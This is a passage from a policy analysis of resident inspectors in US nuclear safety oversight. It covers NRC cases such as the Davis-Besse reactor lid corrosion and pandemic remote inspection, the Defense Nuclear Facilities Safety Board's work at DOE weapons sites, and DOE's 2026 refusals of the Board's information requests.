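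The plant was also short of inspectors when it most needed them. From November 1998 to October 1999 it had one resident instead of two. In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours there, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region. A supporting post at the regional office was vacant during both the 1998 and 2000 refuellings. The last two residents to arrive had not yet qualified as reactor inspectors. The regional office was busy with three other plants that had long shutdowns because of safety problems, and Davis-Besse got less attention because it was considered a "good performer". GAO doubted that full staffing would have been enough, since residents can follow up only a few of the several hundred problem reports a plant writes each month.

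Having an office at the plant also does not mean that an inspector gets close to the reactor lid. The two residents together entered the containment building seven times during each of the 1998 and 2000 refuellings. The task force looked at three other sites for comparison and found that residents at one made 16 entries in a single refuelling, while those at the other two made four or five in a year. It could not draw firm conclusions because the sites differed in their number of reactors and shutdowns, but the range suggests that residents at different plants did quite different amounts of looking.

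Capture may have played a part. The senior resident said he did not follow up because he had inspected the valve corrosion in 1999 and judged the plant's plans for controlling acid to be good. This resembles the risk GAO described in 1979, that inspectors would defend a plant because they had vouched for it. But the visiting specialist and the 2001 team, who had much less contact with the plant's staff, also assumed that the plant had things under control. The inspectors' ignorance and the plant's good reputation explain most of the evidence at least as well as loyalty does.

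The most direct accusation of favouring the owner concerned staff at headquarters, not the resident inspectors. In a first inquiry, published in December 2002, the Inspector General concluded that NRC staff had allowed the delay to February largely because they worried about the financial effect on FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the commissioners unanimously considered one of the five findings partly correct and the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

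Collins accepted that Davis-Besse was an "institutional failure" and listed new training on acid corrosion, a trend review by residents every six months, and in-depth study by inspectors of three to six problems a year. The Inspector General, Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, objected that these measures dealt with boric acid but not with the underlying failure of residents, the region and headquarters to tell each other what they knew. Bell thought better-informed residents would have recognised what report 2000-0782 meant. The inquiry supports Bell on this point, since the warnings about nozzles were at headquarters while the photographs were at the plant.

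The NRC had not fully solved that problem ten years later. In a 2014 survey by the Inspector General's office, only 52 per cent of residents felt they got timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and 20 per cent could not easily identify whom to ask at headquarters (Lochbaum 2014, *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*). Those figures measure residents' opinions and are weak evidence of how many problems went unrecognised as a result.

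A comparison between plants finally exposed the hole. After inspections at other plants found cracks, NRC headquarters worked out which reactors were most likely to have the same fault and pressed their owners to look. A resident who knows one plant very well is badly placed to make that comparison.

### The pandemic of 2020

On 20 March 2020 the NRC made its staff work from home. Dozens of plants were about to refuel, according to Roll Call's *Citing virus, nuclear agency pulls back inspectors* (2020), so residents withdrew just as plants were opening up parts that are normally out of sight. The agency expected residents on site about every three business days, according to Gibbs's *Lessons Learned and Best Practices on Oversight of Operating Reactors*. In between, they followed plant data from home, joined daily meetings remotely and spoke to operators. Regional specialists read records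 at home, sometimes used video and asked residents to look at equipment for them. On 28 May the NRC encouraged its regions to resume scheduling on-site inspections where local conditions allowed.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) gives the fullest account of the results. In 2020, inspectors completed nearly all their procedures at nearly all plants, often with more than the minimum number of samples, and logged about as many hours as in 2018. The gaps were mostly in work that has to be done at a particular time. At nine sites, including Davis-Besse, inspectors did not finish the procedure for refuelling shutdowns and could not make up the missed observations that year. Full mock attacks on plants mostly stopped, and a more limited inspection replaced them at 16 sites.

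One clear benefit of remote work was that plants gave inspectors more and better electronic information than ever before, and NRC staff recommended making that access permanent. It would have helped at Davis-Besse, where the evidence was largely in documents and images, but only if someone had known which ones to open.

A 17-member NRC team concluded that the agency's oversight had been appropriate in the circumstances. The NRC based its assurance of plant safety on residents' visits, conversations, records, findings, completed samples and the performance of equipment. As with the plants' longer safety record, equipment failures are better evidence here than findings, because fewer people were looking for problems.

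The Inspector General's auditors were less satisfied. They thought neither of the NRC's first two reviews was detailed enough to show how the changes affected inspections, and they called the effects on outcomes "unclear and difficult to characterize". Some outsiders had told the agency that less time on site would mean fewer chance observations and fewer opportunities for workers to raise concerns. Inspectors disagreed about whether remote methods should become routine or be kept for emergencies. The NRC planned a further review to decide, among other things, which parts of each procedure must happen on site. The review was due to finish in May 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021).

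The auditors counted completed procedures and hours but gave no count of findings, so the audit does not show whether inspectors found fewer problems, or different ones, while they were away. Even a clear fall in findings could have several explanations. Inspectors may have missed problems they would have seen in person. Plants had also changed how they worked, and a plant that does fewer repairs has fewer chances to leave a valve shut. This can be hard to see in the NRC's records, because a procedure may count as complete with fewer samples if the plant did not carry out the relevant activity. The agency had also set the minimum number of samples as its target for the year, and findings had already been falling since the 2015 guidance on what counts as minor. A rise would be ambiguous too, since inspectors had better access to data.

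Looking at when the faults began would be more informative. If inspectors in 2021 kept finding valves, seals or wiring that had been wrong since the previous spring, and found more of them at plants whose residents had been away longest, that would be decent evidence that absence let problems last. Faults revealed by equipment failures would be a useful check, since their discovery doesn't depend on inspectors. This method would still miss the valve in the opening example, which someone opened after ten days without writing anything down.

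### How far the two tests go

King's count of White findings is the only numerical comparison of residents with visiting teams so far, and none of those findings came from the team inspections. The 2001 visit to Davis-Besse is consistent with that result. The team had a long list of things to inspect and little time, and it chose badly, partly because nobody who knew the plant advised it. But the resident who could have advised it did not think the matter important either, and one case cannot show which failure is more common.

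Davis-Besse also became famous because inspection failed there. If a resident at another plant noticed rust on a filter in 1999 and pressed the managers until they found the leak, there would have been no hole and no inquiry. The case shows that a serious fault can go uncorrected for years at a plant with two residents, but not how often residents prevent one.

The pandemic affected every plant, so it avoids that bias, but it was a weak test in other ways. Residents still came in about twice a week, and visiting specialists stayed away too, so the effect of having fewer residents on site can't be separated from the effect of having fewer visits. The strictest period lasted only ten weeks. The hole at Davis-Besse took at least four years to form, so any damage to a reactor lid that began in the spring of 2020 would probably not have shown up by the end of that year.

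## Resident inspectors at US nuclear weapons sites

The Department of Energy (DOE) hires companies to run its nuclear weapons sites, and for decades it and its predecessors also wrote the safety rules and checked their own compliance. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 drew attention to this arrangement. Congress debated it for nearly two years, and Senator John Glenn led the push for an outside body. Congress doubted that DOE could manage the sites safely and wanted experts who would give it unbiased and timely information, according to slides from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Community Outreach Event* (2025). President Reagan signed the law creating the Board in September 1988, and it started work in October 1989.

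### Strong rights to look, weak powers to act

By law, DOE must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. The Board told Congress that DOE refused some of its requests in 2026 (DNFSB, 2026). The Board can also subpoena witnesses, hold hearings and open formal investigations. It cannot fine anyone or stop work, and DOE's weapons sites do not need a licence from it.

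When informal talks at a site fail, the Board can send DOE a letter of advice, or a letter that requires DOE to report by a set date how it will deal with a problem. If the Secretary of Energy accepts one of the Board's formal recommendations, DOE must publish a plan and carry it out. If the Board sees an "imminent or severe threat" to the public, it can take a recommendation to the President, who makes the final decision.

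A 2023 recommendation, for example, arose from a problem at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Contractors there move radioactive material on roads, some of which run beside steep cliffs and close to the public. DOE requires them to work out what accidents could happen on the way, but the Board's staff found that their analysis left out the possibility of a truck going over a cliff. The Board recommended that DOE improve its guidance on such analyses for all its sites.

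The Board is small for this work, with its staff capped by law at 130 people. In fiscal year 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) answered 181 of its requests for information with more than 3,000 documents. The Board lost its quorum of three members in January 2025, according to *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which also serves the Board. The law lets the chair act without a quorum for up to a year. When the acting chair, Thomas Summers, left that October, one member remained. Before leaving, Summers gave senior staff the authority to demand reports from DOE, so that the Board could still require the department to respond to problems the residents raised.

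### What the residents write each week

The DNFSB's *DOE Defense Nuclear Sites* shows that the 14 residents work at five sites: Hanford in Washington state, Los Alamos, the Pantex Plant in Texas, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which includes the Y-12 uranium plant. Those sites had a resident or a temporary replacement more than 90 per cent of the time in fiscal year 2025. Los Alamos has three residents, one of whom is a fire protection engineer.

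Other active sites each have a "cognizant engineer", who follows the site, is supposed to visit every quarter and writes a monthly report. In the DNFSB's *NNSS Report for November 2025* (2025), the engineer for the Nevada test site noted that the Board's staff had done no work on site that month, but also reported that a maintenance worker had punctured a glove and cut a finger in a contamination area. An overseer with good access can learn about such an event without being there.

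A resident's report usually fills about a page and covers three or four events or concerns. The DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for the week of 15 June describes a glovebox fire that Monday at the plutonium facility. A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves that let people handle dangerous material without touching it. Workers had left a furnace running under a permit for unattended work and came back to an odd smell, then saw smoke and flame. The material in the furnace contained nothing radioactive. A resident who was nearby watched the emergency response from the facility's command post.

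A week later, the DNFSB's residents raised a broader concern with the site's managers. Most gloveboxes in the building lack the automatic fire suppression that DOE standards call for. Since about 2017, managers had justified this with detailed fire hazard evaluations, but the residents found that some changes to glovebox work had gone ahead without a proper evaluation. This concern mattered more than their eyewitness account of the fire because it applied to gloveboxes that had not caught fire.

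Many other items report problems that the host found first. In May 2026, workers at the same building blocked off a ventilation duct while replacing a fan and did not tell the operations centre. The duct was part of the barrier that keeps radioactive material inside the building, so the operators should have applied special restrictions. They discovered the omission the next day and declared a violation, according to the DNFSB's report for 15 May. The incident resembles the shut valve in the opening example, except that here the plant's own staff caught the problem quickly and recorded it. The residents made it public and created a record that someone outside the laboratory could follow up.

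Publishing the residents' reports does have some effect. In the summer of 2025, six workers leaving the building's basement set off radiation monitors because their protective shoe covers were contaminated. Technicians traced the contamination to damaged waste bags. According to the DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending August 8, 2025* (2025), the group responsible for the waste did not attend the meeting about the incident, so the others could not decide on corrective measures. Because the residents' report was public, the story was in a newspaper within three weeks, and the laboratory had to explain itself. Its spokesman told Mencinger (2025), in *Radiation contamination found in LANL's plutonium hub*, that nobody had known whose waste it was when the meeting was called, and that a second meeting with the right group was held immediately afterward. His account and the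 residents' may both be true.

Some weekly reports have no substantive content. The residents filed the DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending October 10, 2025* (2025) "for continuity purposes only" because they were all in Washington for a twice-yearly staff meeting. An inspected site can easily learn the dates of such meetings.

The Board recruits some residents from the industry they will watch. Clinton Jones, a resident at Oak Ridge, had worked since 2020 for the company that ran Y-12, including as a shift manager, and before that had spent eight years in inspection jobs at the NRC, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB appoints trio of new resident inspectors*. Jason Kemp, a resident at Los Alamos, had earlier worked there as an engineer, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB announced new LANL resident inspector*. A former shift manager knows where people skip steps,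 but may also have friends on the shift and see the host's way of doing things as normal from the first day. Kwak would look for cultural capture in these conditions. There is no sign that either man was lenient with a former employer. The Board's managers also evaluate their residents, and one travelled to Los Alamos in June 2026 to do so.

### One building, an audit and three residents

The Los Alamos plutonium facility, known as PF-4, opened in 1978 and covers more than 230,000 square feet. Its workers make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. In 2025 the contractor, Triad National Security, began moving PF-4 to round-the-clock work while crews replaced old equipment. Triad works for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE in charge of weapons, and an NNSA field office at Los Alamos supervises Triad.

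DOE also has an audit office, the Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is independent of the NNSA but answers to the same Secretary. From 1 May to 18 July 2025, a team of nine from that office examined two of PF-4's safety systems, the ventilation and a test installation that uses flammable gas. The team sent Triad written questions before arriving, then interviewed staff, watched tests, walked through the parts of the systems it could reach and read many records. The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety System Management at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026) lists four findings and six lesser deficiencies.

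Two of the findings concerned the aftermath of an earthquake. Triad's safety analysis assumed that the quake would start a single fire, although its own supporting calculation showed that several fires were almost as likely as one. The analysis also underestimated how much radioactive material would leak out of the building, because it modelled the wind as if PF-4 stood alone. Neighbouring buildings can funnel the wind, which lowers the pressure outside PF-4 and draws more air out. With these assumptions corrected, the dose to a member of the public could exceed 25 rem, DOE's benchmark for a serious accident.

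The analysis also assumed that all the fans would stop after the earthquake. The auditors pointed out that the fans blowing air in might keep running after the fans drawing it out had failed. That would raise the pressure inside, and more contaminated air could escape without passing through the filters. Triad had no safety control to prevent this. An inspector walking through PF-4 on an ordinary day would not see the problem, because the fans would be working normally.

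The third finding was about engineering calculations. For example, nobody had calculated whether the building's backup battery would still supply enough voltage at the end of its life and in the cold. Auditors from the same office had found similar errors at Los Alamos in 2022, in work on a fire water pump. Triad had ranked that finding as low in significance, so it never looked for the cause, and closed it after completing 23 corrective actions. In 2025 the auditors judged that Triad had not adequately resolved it. The audit office's follow-up check was useful, but it came three years after the original finding.

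The fourth finding was that Triad did not investigate serious problems well enough. For example, Triad's staff marked a test of a safety system as satisfactory, although the system passed only on the third try, after they had moved valves into the right positions. Nobody investigated how a valve came to be in the wrong position or how long the system had been partly out of action. The auditors found this by reading the test record. They also learned that parts of the building's control system had been failing on and off for about two years without anyone formally recording the problem.

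In May 2025 the residents reported three releases of airborne contamination, one of which happened when a worker knelt on a plastic containment bag and broke its seal, according to the DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending May 23, 2025* (2025). In June a worker punctured a glove while packing up broken glass under a procedure that Triad had not written for such work. That same week the residents reported that construction workers had cut too deep into a concrete floor that helps the building withstand an earthquake. The design allowed a quarter of an inch, but the crew had removed up to two and a quarter inches in places, according to the DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending June 13, 2025* (2025). Triad's engineers concluded that the structure was still sound.

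In July a trailer loaded with drums of radioactive waste came off its truck as it started to move, and the residents looked at the hitch, according to the DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending July 11, 2025* (2025). They also followed an investigation into a wound to a worker in PF-4, caused by a sharp welding electrode that poked through its packaging.

| | DOE audit | Residents |
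|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 May to 18 July 2025 | All year |
| People | Nine, for two safety systems | Three, for the whole laboratory |
| Main evidence | Safety analyses, test records, interviews | Events, meetings, walks around the site |
| Typical problem in this period | A wrong assumption or missing calculation, often years old | A mistake or accident from the past few weeks |
| Publication | May 2026 | Usually within weeks |

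Both groups were concerned with how an earthquake would affect PF-4. The residents reported that a crew had just weakened the floor by cutting into it, and the auditors found weaknesses in the calculations meant to show how the whole building would behave. An audit of ventilation records could easily have missed the cut, and Triad might have patched it with grout before the next visit.

The comparison cannot show which method finds more problems. The auditors chose two systems in advance, while the residents had to follow the whole laboratory, including its waste sites, and often settle small matters in conversation without writing them up. The Board also did not rely on its residents to check the safety analysis. It had written to DOE about the estimate of leakage from PF-4 in August 2022, three years before the audit. In August 2025 its staff completed the *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium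 Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025), which examined a draft that Triad had written to replace the old analysis. Both agencies therefore had specialists reading calculations.

The biggest difference was how soon the public heard. Newspapers and trade journals usually picked up the residents' reports three to six weeks after the week they described. For example, the residents reported mechanical failures in PF-4's elevator on 25 July, and Exchange Monitor covered them on 13 August in *Los Alamos elevator in plutonium facility faces technical failures, DNFSB says* (2025). Some reports took longer, and the one for 16 May did not appear until July. The Department of Energy published its audit on 22 May 2026, ten months after the team finished its work.

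The delay need not have held up repairs, because the auditors had discussed their concerns with Triad and the field office much earlier, in writing and in person. In October 2025 the Board wrote to the Secretary of Energy about gaps in the draft safety analysis, and the press had the letter the next month, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Los Alamos plutonium facility safety systems need improvement, oversight board says*. The NNSA field office approved the new safety analysis in February 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026). But outsiders could not read the auditors' criticism of the old analysis until three months after that approval, so they could not use it to ask, before DOE accepted the new analysis, whether the old assumptions had been repeated.

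Residents can also watch how a site responds to an audit after the auditors leave. In August 2025 they reported that the NNSA field office had rejected Triad's plan for fixing fire protection problems that DOE auditors had found at a waste building in 2024. Triad had started choosing fixes before it had worked out the causes, according to the DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending August 22, 2025* (2025). The field office gave Triad 60 days to try again. A similar mistake in response to the 2022 finding went uncorrected until the audit office returned.

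That check depended on the field office having enough people to do it. The 2025 auditors thought its oversight was generally effective but noted that a single engineer covered 17 active safety systems in the plutonium area. By May 2026 the office had about 75 per cent of its planned staff and expected to lose several more people, many of them in safety oversight, according to the DNFSB's report for 29 May. The staffing plan was made before work at the site increased. Three residents are too few to do the field office's work themselves, but they told its leaders and their own managers that they were concerned, as Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB inspectors raise concerns over NNSA staffing at Los Alamos* (2026) reports.

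### The drum that Los Alamos sent to Carlsbad

The worst recent accident in this system began at a site with resident inspectors and ended at one without them, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) near Carlsbad, New Mexico. DOE buries waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements there, in a salt bed nearly half a mile underground. On 5 February 2014 a truck hauling salt caught fire underground, and the workers evacuated. Nine days later, in an unrelated event, a drum of waste burst. An air monitor raised the alarm, but some radioactive material reached the surface, and about twenty workers took in small amounts. WIPP did not resume burying waste until 2017.

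The Board had no resident at WIPP in 2014 and still had none in November 2025. A resident there might have noticed the poor upkeep of vehicles underground, which is visible on a walk-through, but probably not the problem inside the drum that burst, because the drum arrived closed. DOE's investigators traced the burst to Los Alamos, where workers had mixed nitrate salts with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. They should have used a mineral absorbent, because wheat-based litter can react with nitrates and heat up.

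The Board had staff stationed at Los Alamos when workers packed that drum, but the error was hard for them to catch. The written procedure mistakenly called for an organic absorbent, so an inspector who compared the work with the procedure would have seen workers following it. Catching the mistake took someone who knew the chemistry and asked whether the two materials could safely be mixed. The same mixture also went into many drums without any immediate sign of trouble, and the residents had a large laboratory to cover. Like the inspectors at Davis-Besse, they could be close to the hazard without recognizing it.

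Mistakes of this type still happen. After an electrode went through a worker's glove in 2025, Triad's investigators found that the glovebox safety team had never reviewed the procedure for sharp objects, because of an error in a system that relied on manual entries. They also found that Triad did not treat new packaging as a change that needed a hazard review. A resident would not have learned of a missed review by watching the work, but would have had a better chance by sampling procedures and asking who had checked them.

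Visiting specialists have caught a serious problem at WIPP since the accident. DOE built a new ventilation system that is meant to send underground air through filters when monitors detect radioactivity. In May 2024 the Board warned that DOE had never tested those monitors in the salty dust where they would have to work. DOE agreed to keep the filters on all the time until it knew whether the monitors would work there. The Board did not need a resident inspector or the power to stop the project, though it helped that DOE had a cheap and safe alternative.

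### A complaint about sealed parts

Pantex, the plant near Amarillo where workers assemble and take apart US nuclear weapons, has resident inspectors. In a 2021 case, employees raised concerns with the Board about lax discipline in work on nuclear explosives, weak training and too much overtime. The Board confirmed some of these concerns and wrote to DOE, which improved the training, according to the DNFSB's *Addressing Safety Allegations from Workers and the Public*.

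A later case concerned parts that Pantex receives from elsewhere. Some of these parts protect workers during assembly, and their failure could cause anything from an injury to a scattering of plutonium or, at the extreme, an accidental nuclear detonation. A factory in Kansas City makes most of the non-nuclear parts, and Sandia National Laboratories, based in Albuquerque, designs most of what that factory makes. Many of the safety components arrive sealed, so people at Pantex generally cannot inspect them, and a resident inspector would not learn whether they were good by watching assembly.

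In April 2024 someone the Board has not named sent it a confidential complaint. The complainant alleged that the Kansas City factory's quality checks were inadequate, that Sandia was too ready to accept faulty parts, that Sandia's managers punished people for raising concerns and that the NNSA was supervising all this poorly. The Board opened a formal investigation that May. It had no general authority over the factory, but the law allowed it to look at work there that affected safety at Pantex. Its staff interviewed about 40 current and former employees, and the Board sent its report (DNFSB, 2025) to the Secretary on 17 October 2025, the day before Summers's term ended.

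The investigators found no immediate danger from any particular component, but they did find weaknesses that made a bad part more likely to be accepted. Sandia could approve parts that departed from the design, and one approval had let the factory use more than 300 gauges that might not have been accurate enough. Prosecutors had charged one of the factory's gauge engineers with fraud in buying gauges. Some components had several departures from their design, each approved separately, and nobody had formally assessed in good time whether the combination made the component unsafe.

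Several people at Sandia told the investigators that managers had retaliated against them for raising concerns, by taking away duties, marking down their performance or leaving them out of meetings. The Board treated this evidence with caution because it had interviewed only a few people, who did not necessarily represent their organisations. But few engineers have the clearance and knowledge to spot a fault in a weapon part, so it matters if even a handful stay silent. DOE had a programme for raising concerns outside the chain of command, but most of the people the Board interviewed did not know about it.

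The Board listed 19 possible improvements and asked the NNSA to prioritize five, including finding out how widespread the fear of retaliation was at Sandia. It asked DOE to respond within 180 days, by 15 April 2026 (DNFSB, 2025). Only a summary is public because the full report contains controlled information.

Some of the allegations resembled concerns that other reviewers had raised in 2010 and 2020, and the Board had been tracking similar trends. Earlier audits had seen parts of the problem without ending it. The complaint prompted the Board to examine the problem as a whole, and its power to compel access let it trace the problem from Pantex back to two other sites. The investigation took 18 months from the complaint to the report. Residents may help less directly in cases like this, by being someone a worker already knows, but that would help little in Kansas City, where the Board has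 no resident.

### The plan of 2018

The Board has a small staff to divide between the sites and Washington. In 2018 its acting chairman, Bruce Hamilton, proposed nearly doubling the number of residents while sharply cutting the headquarters staff. The argument for this is that residents watch the work every day, while engineers in Washington mostly read about it. Opponents, including New Mexico's two senators, feared that a much smaller Board would provide weaker oversight.

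A transfer that summer illustrates both sides' arguments. The Board posted Matthew Duncan, on its technical staff since 2000, to Oak Ridge as a resident, according to ExchangeMonitor. Duncan had led its safety oversight of two other national laboratories, a waste building at Los Alamos, a uranium plant under construction at Y-12 and tritium work at three sites. The move gave Oak Ridge an inspector with 18 years' experience and unusually broad knowledge of other sites, but it also meant that headquarters lost someone who could recognise a problem at one site because it had already come up at another. The NRC eventually found the hole at Davis-Besse through that kind of comparison.

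The work at PF-4 and in Kansas City mostly supports the critics. Finding a bad assumption in an earthquake analysis, or tracing a gauge through three organisations, takes specialists who can spend months on it, and residents' daily duties leave them little time for that. But the critics object to cutting specialists to add residents, which is little reason to oppose adding residents if the specialists stay. The Board did not have to make that trade in full. The President's budget request for fiscal year 2026 kept the Board's staff at about 120, and the Board now has 14 residents, more than when Hamilton made the proposal.

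The Board has also combined the two jobs. Leigh Lin, who became a resident at Savannah River in 2021, had been the Board's engineer for that site and for WIPP, and had reviewed safety analyses at several others. In fiscal year 2025 the residents themselves completed six studies across the sites, each on one subject, such as earthquake safety or cybersecurity. A resident at Hanford who works on one of these studies at least sees how Los Alamos handles the same problem.

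## The 2026 dispute over access to the weapons sites

The Board's residents work on Department of Energy property and get much of their information from DOE's reports, databases and meetings. The law meant to keep that information available promises the Board "prompt and unfettered access" and lets the Secretary of Energy refuse only an individual who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for the job. The Board must tell Congress twice a year which of its written requests the Secretary has denied. In July 2026 it listed eight denials and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

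### The quarrel of 2018

In May 2018 DOE replaced its order on dealings with the Board. The new order, 140.1, sharply limited the Board's access to DOE's contractors, according to Defense Daily, and let DOE decide what access was appropriate. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that DOE officials described the changes as benign. Joyce Connery, a Board member who later chaired it, said that old buildings, a changing workforce and pressure to produce more weapons parts made a "perfect storm for accidents to happen".

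Congress sided with the Board in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusing access. The act also barred the Board from publishing DOE's "deliberative" material, such as drafts and internal advice, and so confirmed that the Board could receive it. GAO later found that DOE had been wrong to claim the final say. DOE issued a revised order in June 2020, according to its own guide (DOE 2024).

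In February 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding, which Congress had told them to write. A supplement that June covered practical matters such as the Board's access to site databases and meetings. According to Exchange Monitor, DOE refused no requests in 2021 or in the first half of 2022. The dispute had taken nearly four years to settle, from the order to the memorandum.

### Who kept working in the autumn of 2025

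When government funding lapsed in the autumn of 2025, the NNSA sent most of its federal employees home, for the first time in recent history. Its contractors continued their nuclear work. The Board's residents also kept working, because the Board classes them as "excepted" employees, whom the law allows to work through a lapse. The NRC classes its residents the same way.

Lee (2026), the Board's only remaining member, wrote to the Secretary the following April that the largest gap was among DOE's own observers, the NNSA facility representatives who watch the contractors' daily work. They needed permission from their field offices to keep working. Six of the seven offices eventually gave it to some of them, but the duties they could perform did not always match what the contractors were doing. Some contractors did significant work with little federal observation. Lee reported no accident as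 a result.

In the week to 7 November, residents at Savannah River were checking how a construction crew had changed its drilling after a worker injured a thumb, according to the DNFSB's *Savannah River Site Activity Report for Week Ending November 7, 2025* (2025). Coverage was incomplete during the lapse, because the October staff meeting took all the Los Alamos residents to Washington.

### Six months of refusals

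On 6 January 2026 Lee (2026) told Congress that the Secretary had not formally denied any requests, but that DOE was answering some late or not at all. One delay had already kept the Board from advising on fire protection at an underground laboratory that the NNSA is building in Nevada for subcritical experiments, which test nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss the subject. During that time, the NNSA's leaders conditionally approved an exemption from DOE's fire and life safety requirements, although the agency's own expert analysis had found no technical justification for one.

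Later that month the NNSA began to withdraw information that the Board's staff had long received. On 28 January it refused to let them rejoin its regular safety call with its sites. The next day its Nevada field office stopped, without warning, sending them its fortnightly reports, and in February it cut off their access to site databases.

The memorandum that DOE officials later cited for such refusals was dated 10 March, after these first steps. James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's cleanup office sent it to field office managers. If staff believed a request might exceed the Board's authority, or were unsure about it, they were to provide nothing at first, tell the Board they needed to review the request, and pass it to headquarters and the lawyers. They were also to withhold drafts of safety standards. The Board's acting general counsel sent objections to DOE's lawyers on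 18 March and asked for a meeting, but had received no reply six weeks later.

On 29 April Lee (2026) wrote to the Secretary, Chris Wright, and listed 12 staff requests that DOE had not properly met, along with seven overdue reports and other commitments. Lee asked for a plan to meet the requests, or a formal refusal from the Secretary, within 30 days. Wright sent neither, and the NNSA refused four more requests. On 10 July Lee (2026) reported the eight explicit refusals to Congress.

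| What the Board's staff asked for | DOE's stated reason |
|---|---|
| A place on the NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | The call is for NNSA staff and contractors only |
| Fortnightly safety and operations reports from Nevada, in full | Some of the content does not concern defence nuclear facilities |
| Fortnightly schedules of safety analysis work in Nevada, in full | As above |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 field office | "Deliberative or pre-decisional" |
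| Meetings on planned upgrades to buildings and equipment | Pre-decisional, and largely about other kinds of facility |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | "Intended strictly for internal purposes" |
| Council meetings on subcritical experiments | An "internal review" had decided against it |
| Schedules of those experiments | Beyond the Board's mission |

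DOE had left other requests unanswered for so long that Lee counted them as refusals. They included requests for a draft plan to improve the production of plutonium pits and for a finished study of the same work by DOE's audit office.

None of the eight refusals kept an inspector out of a building. The NNSA still let Board staff into the Nevada site but told them less about the work there. On 16 April, staff walked through facilities at the site and met the field office's lawyer about its refusals to provide information, according to the DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026).

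The Board had to abandon one safety review halfway. Workers at Pantex use electrical testers on nuclear weapons while assembling or dismantling them, and a faulty tester could send current into a nuclear explosive. The testers also confirm that some safety components work, which matters because many of those components arrive sealed. The Board's staff asked the NNSA, Pantex and Sandia for 33 documents and held meetings in January and February. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum was dated, the NNSA paused its help while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction over the review. It had given no answer by July. DOE had also missed the April deadline for responding to the Board's investigation of the safety components.

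### Testing DOE's reasons

McConnell and Sosson started with the fair point that the Board only advises the Secretary, who runs the sites and makes the decisions. They wrote that field offices had sometimes complained of Board staff asking for more than the law allowed. They also wrote that DOE had to protect its deliberations and the executive privileges of the President and the Secretary.

Officials have some reason to keep drafts private, since people may write more candidly if outsiders will not read them. But Congress addressed this concern after the 2018 order by letting the Board see deliberative material and forbidding it to publish any. DOE accepted this in its revised order, which was still in force in April 2026, and in the 2022 memorandum of understanding. McConnell and Sosson wrote that their instructions should prevail over any conflicting DOE order until DOE rewrote it. Their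 instructions may override an internal order, but they cannot change a statute. Executive privilege is a harder question because it is based on the Constitution, but presidents mostly invoke it against Congress and the courts, and the Board is part of the executive branch.

DOE's second main reason was that some requests fell outside the Board's remit. Under the law, the Board's functions do not include the safety of atomic weapons. The next sentence of the law, which McConnell and Sosson left out, entitles the Board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its functions. In Lee's account, Congress wanted the Board to oversee the assembly and dismantling of weapons but not their design. The electrical testers are close to that line because they check parts of the weapon as well as protecting workers. The NNSA therefore had reason to question whether requests about them fell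 within the Board's remit. But the law leaves the Board to judge what information it needs, and a review that is still unfinished after four months is not "prompt".

DOE has a stronger case for redacting material about non-nuclear buildings, over which the Board has no authority. A field office's fortnightly report will naturally cover some of them. But redacting those parts lets the office under scrutiny decide what matters to nuclear safety. A power failure in an ordinary workshop, for example, might come from a fault in a line that also serves a plutonium building.

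The other reasons are weaker. One was that the documents were internal, but almost any document an inspector wants to see was written for internal purposes. Some DOE career officials argued that they need not answer a Board without a quorum, but Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on one. This reading of the law comes largely from the Board, which has an interest in it. Still, the statute's wording supports it, and GAO had rejected DOE's central claim the last time DOE made it.

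### Why meetings and drafts matter more to a resident

Auditors can do much of their work from finished documents. The team that examined PF-4 in 2025 read test records and safety analyses that would still have been available six months later. A resident's main advantage is hearing about work early enough to watch or question it, which depends on access to schedules and meetings.

In June 2026 the contractor that looks after Hanford's waste tanks noticed a series of errors in its electrical hazard assessments, and a resident inspector attended its first meeting about the causes. The resident noted that, in at least one case, staff had for several years based each assessment mainly on the previous one (DNFSB, *Hanford Site Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending June 26, 2026*, 2026). An auditor might have found the same problem in the files a year later, but by attending the meeting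 the resident could raise it before the contractor had chosen its remedies.

Overseers also learn from meetings which documents to ask for. The Board's staff learned from the calendar appointment for the NNSA's safety call that DOE was listing regulations that might expire. The NNSA later closed that call to them. The staff asked for the list by 18 December 2025 and never received it. In May 2026 DOE issued a rule adding expiry provisions to several of its regulations.

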